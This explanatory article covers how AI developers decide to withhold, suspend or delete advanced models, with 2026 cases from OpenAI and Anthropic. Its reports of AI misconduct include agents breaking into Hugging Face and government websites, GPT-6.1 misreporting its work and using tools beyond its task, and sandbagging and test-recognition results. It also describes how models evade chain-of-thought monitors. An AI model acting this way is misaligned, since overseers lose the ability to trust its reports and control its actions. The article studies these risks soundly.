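# Withholding or Shutting Down an AGI the World Is Not Ready For

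## What withholding, suspending and deleting an AGI each mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one. A company that believes it has succeeded may doubt that anyone should use the system, because it might act in ways its makers did not intend, criminals might exploit it, or governments and labour markets might not have time to adjust. The company could release the system anyway, keep it for its own staff, switch it off or delete it. These options differ in what they prevent and in whether the company can reverse them. No developer has publicly shut down a system that it called AGI, so the evidence comes from related cases, most of them from 2026.

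The question became practical in September 2026. On the 3rd, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, and that the company made no official claim. By 8 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had declared that AGI had arrived, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). Both executives had a commercial interest in saying so, because OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that trained it.

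### No agreed test for AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the system with one well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of cognition from psychological tests for people, weights each at 10%, and defines AGI as a score of 100%. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. If it stored no new long-term memories, it could score at most 90% on the Hendrycks scale but might still outperform people at most paid work. A system that matched an educated adult in all ten areas would score 100%, though specialists might still outperform it in most jobs.

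ARC Prize, a foundation that tests machine reasoning, has a third definition of AGI: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out. Astra's best score was 99.9%, and at its highest effort setting it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* still says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike the outside world. By mid-November, leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so the test no longer separates them.

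Better tests may not end the dispute. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define AGI, because people differ widely and nobody has settled which tasks count or how to add up abilities. Researchers also draw the line in different places. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who holds that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

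For some years the term "AGI" had legal force, because under a contract Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces how the trigger changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to press reports in December 2024, the two companies had tied it to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. New terms in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. In September, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in a press report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. By then the definition had no contractual effect. With the panel gone, the decision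 whether to withhold, suspend or delete an AGI starts with the developer's own opinion that it has built one.

Even if a perfect test showed that a system outscored 99% of adults on every mental faculty, its developer might still not know whether to turn it on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes ranking a system against a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties. The ranking covers these capabilities but leaves out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks or how far it shares human values. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless consider propensities critical to decisions about deployment.

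### Weights, copies and access

A trained model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. The weights do nothing until someone loads them onto computers. Each loaded instance is a running copy, and a company with millions of customers runs many copies at once. Anyone else who has the weights and enough computers can run copies too.

Suspension means stopping all the running copies but keeping the weights, so the developer can restart the model. Deletion means destroying every copy of the weights, so the developer could bring the model back only by training it again. Destroying every copy is difficult. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists access through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services as well as OpenAI's own, and Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. To delete Astra, OpenAI would probably have to track down copies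 in other companies' data centres and deal with Microsoft's legal rights to the model.

The weights are also only part of what people use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, counts the databases and prompts around a model as part of the AI system because they strongly affect what it can do. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes. At the same effort setting, it scored 98.6% when ARC Prize let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long sessions. A developer can therefore weaken a system without changing the weights, by removing its tools and memory. But someone who stole the weights could add tools that the developer never tried.

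Release means giving people outside the developer access to a model. Usually they send requests to copies that the developer or its cloud partners run, and the developer can cut off their access. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't retrieve the copies people download, so it can no longer suspend or delete the model.

Withholding means not releasing a finished model, though the company that built it can still use it heavily. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use the most advanced systems internally first and never release some of them, because a company that automates its own research can pull ahead of competitors and has little reason to share the systems that let it do so. Legal duties mostly begin at release, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), but the wording of the law may reach further. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American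 and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release.

### The options

A developer with doubts has six main courses short of full release, and it can combine them.

| Option | What it prevents | What it leaves in place | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Outside use until the developer lifts the delay | Internal use; weights that someone could steal | Yes, by releasing |
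| Release to selected users | Use by people the developer has not vetted | Misuse by vetted users; economic effects of their work with it | Yes, by widening or ending access, though users keep what they have already made |
| Internal use only | All authorised outside use | Every danger of a running system, with fewer outsiders watching | Yes, by releasing or suspending |
| Suspension | Any action by the copies that the developer stops | The weights; any stolen or escaped copy | Yes, by restarting |
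| Deletion | Restart, and later theft of the weights | Any copy the developer missed; the means of building another | Only by training again, perhaps with a different result |
| Stopping the training of successors | Stronger systems from this developer | The present system; rivals' work | Yes, but not the lost time |

OpenAI used most of the milder options within a few months in 2026. It slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after judging that the model's hacking ability might reach "critical", a danger level it had defined in advance. It then gave Astra to a limited set of organisations some days before paying customers, and kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers. On 8 September it revealed that a stronger model, used internally but not released, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone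 to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI also partially halted work on successors, pausing parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In each case the company slowed or narrowed work it meant to continue. These cases don't show whether a developer would leave a finished, profitable model switched off. Brockman said at a product launch that he believes AGI has arrived.

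### Three meanings of "not ready"

A developer that calls the world "not ready" may mean that nobody can trust the system, that people would misuse it, or that institutions could not cope with its effects even if everyone used it as intended. These concerns call for different responses, though all three appear in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay against building AGI soon.

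Keeping customers away from an AGI does little to address worries about the system itself. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, without any customer's help. Internal copies may even be more dangerous than the public version. Stix and colleagues point out that they can run with different safeguards and permissions, and that the company may use them to help build the next model. A system with hidden aims could then influence its successor. A developer that distrusts its system therefore has reason to suspend it, and to halt work on successors if the fault may lie in the training method. Some guarded testing inside the company still has to continue, because researchers can hardly diagnose a system they never run.

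The risk of misuse depends on who has access. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, which helps the people who repair software as much as those who attack it. Suspension would deny the model to both groups. The developer can instead try to separate them by releasing the model to selected users and having it refuse some requests from everyone else. At launch, Astra would review code for flaws but refused to write working demonstrations of an attack, and OpenAI planned looser limits for defenders in its Daybreak programme. This approach works only while the weights stay secret and the developer vets users well. It also depends on the developer acting in good faith, and Stix and colleagues treat a company that quietly gathers power through internal use as one of their two main threats.

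Vetting customers does not address the effects of ordinary, permitted use, such as an employer replacing its staff with AGI. Keep The Future Human argues on this ground that safeguards inside the model cannot prevent job losses or the concentration of power, and that people could adapt, if at all, "only with much more time". Its case rests more on analogy and competitive incentives than on measurement, but the distinction between misuse and the effects of permitted use holds even if its forecast is wrong. Unprepared institutions are a reason to delay general release, but the delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare. Restricting AGI to internal use is a poor substitute, because a company that runs it for its own benefit may still concentrate power.

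Suspension addresses all three worries for as long as it lasts and no other copy is running, but it also prevents every benefit the system would have brought. Suspension gives far more protection than a developer needs if its only fear is hackers.

### What deactivation leaves behind

Suspension and deletion, the two forms of deactivation, each remove only one system. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, with other models helping to supervise the training. According to Revell's report, another 400,000 chips are on the way. If OpenAI had deleted Astra's weights the day after the launch, it would still have had the chips, the training data, the supervising models and engineers who knew which choices had worked. A second attempt would therefore have started from a better position than the first.

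The gap might have been short. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a newer version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after Astra's release. That interval is an imperfect guide, because OpenAI still had Astra while it built GPT-6.2 and might have needed longer without it. But a developer that wants to remove the capability for a time, and not just one model that has it, would also have to stop training successors. Even then, its decision would apply only to its own staff and computers.

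## Deciding that the system is not safe enough to release

Developers judge whether a new system is too dangerous mainly by using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. The company sets these thresholds before it has a finished product to sell, which should make them harder to relax later.

### How a threshold works

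OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits). It is also Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

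Staff cannot test whether a model is dangerous by letting it attack a real power grid, so they use substitute tests with threshold scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes four such tests in biology, each a set of questions about laboratory work. On 322 questions about virus experiments that had gone wrong, the threshold was 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%. On a quiz about practical know-how, the threshold was 80% and Astra scored only 63%. But it had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model, which raised the score to 90%. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated its biological capability as High "precautionarily".

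The scores therefore inform a judgement that people still have to make. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company can still release a system that crosses a threshold, but it must first satisfy itself that its safeguards match the danger.

### What the companies have promised

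In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The commitments are voluntary. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so the promise to stop never applies to a company that declares its safeguards sufficient.

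Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model. The September 2025 edition extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic's policy now relies more on published risk reports.

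In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Every major AI company had recently reported cyber incidents. Without a shared test, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards or a lower safety standard.

### Astra, from first warning to release

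On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of testing its model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. OpenAI also told the White House of its plans. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

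OpenAI already had another reason to slow down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research computers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat whatever behaviour earned a high score. Models at this stage often run code and use tools, so they can do harm during training. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and added that its largest planned run remained on hold.

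That larger run was for future versions of Astra, not the version OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August under new security requirements but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September the company moved from "cannot rule out" to concluding that Astra was Critical, the first model it had given that rating. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the whole delay was "a certain number of weeks" and attributed it partly to the break-in and partly to extra safety work.

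The evidence for the Critical rating grew stronger over those weeks. OpenAI reported at launch that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. The perfect score was weaker evidence than it appeared, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled and that was already public. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

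OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, though the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system also took 12 hours.

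The same system card included more cautious results from the security company Irregular. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The phrase "many hardened systems" does not specify a number, so both sets of results are compatible with the rating, and OpenAI had to decide how much was enough. Later evidence supports its decision. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access.

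### The safeguards that made release acceptable

OpenAI released Astra, a model it had just rated Critical, because it judged that its safeguards now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company had to guard against criminals who might use Astra and against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse criminals more firmly. On a set of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, while Sol refused 59%. The comparison is somewhat biased in Astra's favor, because the requests came from attack programs that OpenAI had instructed to get past its earlier models. But half came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra did not improve just by memorizing familiar tricks. The figures are also for the model alone, and the released product has additional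 programs that check requests and answers and can block them.

Astra wrote a working demonstration of an attack in 2.4% of test cases under the settings for ordinary users and in 92% under Daybreak Blue, the settings for vetted defenders. OpenAI had therefore judged Astra safe for each group under that group's settings, but neither judgement covers the model without these limits. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the tighter limits would block some legitimate security work and warned that the monitors might interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

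The safeguard against misalignment was a layered monitoring system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts inside the company is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the monitored models' computing use. This is a substantial running cost that gives the company a lasting commercial reason to trim the system.

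Astra also behaved better than Sol in tests. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut, which required attacking the surrounding test equipment. Sol attacked it in more than half of the runs, and Astra never did. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and tempting permissions, 18.8% of Sol's runs had an unauthorised or harmful outcome, compared with 3.4% of Astra's.

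Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Its chain of thought was less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and it was better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline among its main points, but OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged Astra less likely to misbehave in the first place. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), an industry analysis published the next day, also highlighted the decline. OpenAI's argument is reasonable only if its tests of behaviour are trustworthy, because poorer monitoring makes it harder to discover that they were not.

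### The model OpenAI cancelled and the one after it

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. OpenAI's researchers had expected the model to improve most at working without human help, and in internal tests it did become more persistent. It also hid what it had or had not done, and used outside tools and services beyond its task without asking permission (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

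Press accounts disagree about how final the decision was. Beaumont's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Ray and Gangwar described it as a cancellation, though Gangwar thought a later release was possible. Beaumont adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

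OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, the model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, substantially reduced these omissions. According to passages of the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month, the model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

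GPT-6 Astra crossed the hacking threshold and OpenAI still released it, with restrictions, so the threshold does not explain why the company released two of these models and cancelled the third. GPT-6.1 failed because of its propensities, and Jain's explanation did not depend on the model being too capable. An AGI would presumably cross every capability threshold a company had set. The decision to release it would then depend on evidence about its behaviour, for which companies have fewer fixed thresholds.

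On the published evidence, OpenAI seems to have judged each model by whether it behaved at least as well as the last one it had released. GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol on most measures. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 was apparently worse and GPT-6.2 was about the same. This is an inference, and OpenAI may have absolute standards that it has not published. A relative standard would be weak, because Sol, the first model used for comparison, had attacked forbidden equipment in more than half of OpenAI's hardest tests. A model could behave much better than Sol and still be unsafe.

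The public record does not show how much GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 differed. Both sometimes reported their own work inaccurately. OpenAI described GPT-6.2's omissions and a partial remedy, but the accounts of GPT-6.1 contain no failure rates. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the information released did not show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. Baronchelli still thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and compared the company to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. The comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

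### When the model recognises the test

Behavioural tests are reliable evidence only if the model acts in them as it would in use. Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra for strategic deception. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. However, in 41% of Astra's samples at one high effort setting, and 51% at the highest, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

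OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by using records of real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra produce the next step in each, while another model imitated the computer's responses. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's. Its advantage stayed about the same when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being in a test. This is the best evidence in the system card that the improvement was real. But Astra may still have recognised some tests without writing that it had, and its shorter, less revealing notes make that harder to check.

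Awareness of a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, and in some runs it invented false identities to win their developers' trust. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected a simulation, sometimes correctly. If it attacked only when it was right about that, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. The institute did not think it safe to assume this, because other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

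A model could also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Sol and Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra had been told to sandbag, and OpenAI did not report that it had done so on its own initiative. Still, a capability threshold works only if the model tries its best, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety when the model can hide its skill.

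### The burden of proof

On 7 August OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, and on 1 September it said that Astra was above it. Acting when a company can't show that a model is below the threshold is more protective than waiting until it finds that the model is above it, because the company adds safeguards while the evidence is still coming in. It also produces more false alarms. These will become more common as models reach the top of existing tests, because a company can't use a test on which every new model scores 100% to show that a model is below the threshold.

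For release, the developer has the harder task of proving that bad behaviour is rare enough. Even a model that gets through 500 independent trials without a failure could have a true failure rate as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI's 34 serious flags amount to 0.063% of tasks, a rate that would mean about 630 incidents over a million tasks. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from that of its customers, so the true figure for customers could be higher or lower. Six days after the launch, it amended the system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

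Some risks may not appear in any test of a single model. Baronchelli argues that groups of interacting agents can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone do not predict, and cites the coordinated activity in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had begun to test how its agents respond to messages from strangers, but it did not measure contact between agents working for the same user, even though it had already noticed such contact inside the company.

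Fixing a failure in one test does not show that the fault is gone. Fazl Barez, who leads Oxford's AI governance initiative, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem "does not necessarily address the underlying issue". This applies to GPT-6.2 if OpenAI trained it on the faults it found in GPT-6.1. Barez wants evidence from situations that developers did not use to fix the problem. OpenAI did some of this for GPT-6 Astra by building several tests after training had ended.

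### The developer marks its own work

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, designed most of the tests, decided how long outsiders could examine the model, and judged its own safeguards sufficient. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* objected in August that there was no referee and that OpenAI was asking the world to trust it to slow down. Outside testers took part in September, but under tight limits. Apollo had three days, and the UK institute ran out of time to test how well monitors could catch Astra when it worked as an agent, the use that worried OpenAI most.

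OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that self-assessment means something. It published Apollo's doubts and its own finding that Astra was harder to monitor, and it withheld a major product just before a conference where it could have announced the release. But a company that withholds one model at its own discretion can also release the next at its own discretion. In September OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate good behaviour, but it did not say what the limit was. Two months later it released GPT-6.2, which was better at evading monitors in some tests, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the limit had been crossed.

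The academics who welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 disagreed about the remedy. Barez called for independent oversight and saw momentum for a slowdown, but feared that companies might capture the regulation. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was irrelevant and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Baronchelli wanted to slow deployment while research continued. Each of these proposals would require someone outside OpenAI to see the results for GPT-6.1 and check whether GPT-6.2 had to meet the same standard.

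## Deciding that society is not prepared for it

OpenAI could test Astra as often as it liked because it had the model, but a developer judging whether society is prepared has to assess things it does not own and mostly cannot inspect, such as other companies' software, hospitals, courts and labour markets. Society's preparedness can also change while the model stays the same. An attack on a browser flaw may be dangerous in April but useless by June against anyone who has installed the fix, even though the model that devised it would get the same safety test score in both months. A developer could therefore trust its model's behaviour and still withhold it because society is not prepared.

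### What would count as ready

In cybersecurity, society is ready when defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers using the model can exploit them. Someone has to find each flaw, confirm it, report it to the software's maintainers and write a patch to fix it, which users then have to install. Researchers record many flaws in a shared catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE, and security companies track which ones criminals have exploited. Public data on patch installation is much weaker, even though a patch protects only the machines that have it.

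Biological defenses cannot be updated overnight the way software can. Readiness would mean that laboratories notice an unfamiliar pathogen early, that firms selling made-to-order DNA refuse dangerous orders, and that governments can produce tests and vaccines within weeks. The Global Health Security Index scores countries on capacities like these. It ranked the United States first in 2019, and more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19, so a developer should not take a high score as proof that a country would cope.

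For employment, society is prepared if people who lose their jobs to AI can keep an income until they find other work. The International Monetary Fund publishes an AI Preparedness Index that covers skills and labour policy among other things, but a developer cannot use a national score to work out how many people a particular model would displace. Unemployment figures are more concrete, but they are available only after the layoffs.

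Public administration is ready if agencies and courts can handle far more applications, complaints and forged documents than they do now. Many publish their backlogs, but these reflect past demand and are little help in predicting what would happen if filings rose tenfold. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have already had this problem on a small scale. In 2026, they received so many reports of flaws from AI tools that some asked for fewer.

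An AGI would strain all four areas at once. Cybersecurity is the only one where a developer can get relevant numbers within weeks, and it is also the area with the most complete case so far. The first public case was about propaganda.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it released a version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights) and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), calls this method staged release, in which the company publishes progressively larger versions and studies risks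 and benefits between releases. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

The pauses did produce evidence. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious. It also estimated that a program to detect machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful.

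By November OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of a million human-written posts, it would accuse 50,000 people. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector was too inaccurate to use alone, so the defence it had asked for was not ready, but it released the full model anyway. Readers had rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72, and the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Withholding the model was also no longer achieving much, because more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version five times as large.

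The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says the harms feared from GPT-2 never materialised, and attributes this partly to alternatives that were already available. This doesn't show whether the caution worked, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful to propagandists anyway. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, also hoped it would set a precedent, and told MIT Technology Review that anyone who built AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. For the next seven years, companies mostly chose to release their models with added safeguards rather than withhold them.

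### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the technical case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found, and asked it to build working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

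It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

The argument that society was not prepared rested on another figure from the same post: more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unfixed. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, once people had used them to clean up old code and check new code before shipping it. But they thought attackers might gain more in the meantime if companies released the models carelessly.

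Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, in a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It warned that securing the world's software "might take years", while AI was likely to advance substantially within months, so it is very unlikely to have planned to wait until the repairs were complete.

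### What defenders repaired

About six weeks later, Anthropic published an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It said that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun and that its count probably left out some patches, but admitted that it was adding to the load on "an already-overloaded security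 ecosystem".

Over the same weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic's explanation is that these companies could change their code directly, while open-source repairs usually go through volunteers. If so, a shortage of people to write and check patches limited repairs more than a lack of access to the best model did.

Later counts are harder to compare. Anthropic announced in October that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them rated serious so far, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The severity figure came from a survey of only some partners, and "verified" does not mean repaired. A month later, the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming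 Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws, with only 217 marked as fixed. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 exaggerates the failure because the ledger includes findings that Anthropic has not yet reported to anyone (Anthropic, 2026), and maintainers cannot fix flaws they don't know about. The ledger also omits any repairs that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners made to their own products but have not published, as *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out in reply to VulnCheck. Even allowing for both problems, 15 new fixes in two months is a poor result.

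### The charge of marketing

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, called Anthropic's Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing" and compared the company to one that builds a bomb and then sells shelters to customers it chooses, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports. OpenAI soon announced that it would keep its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public.

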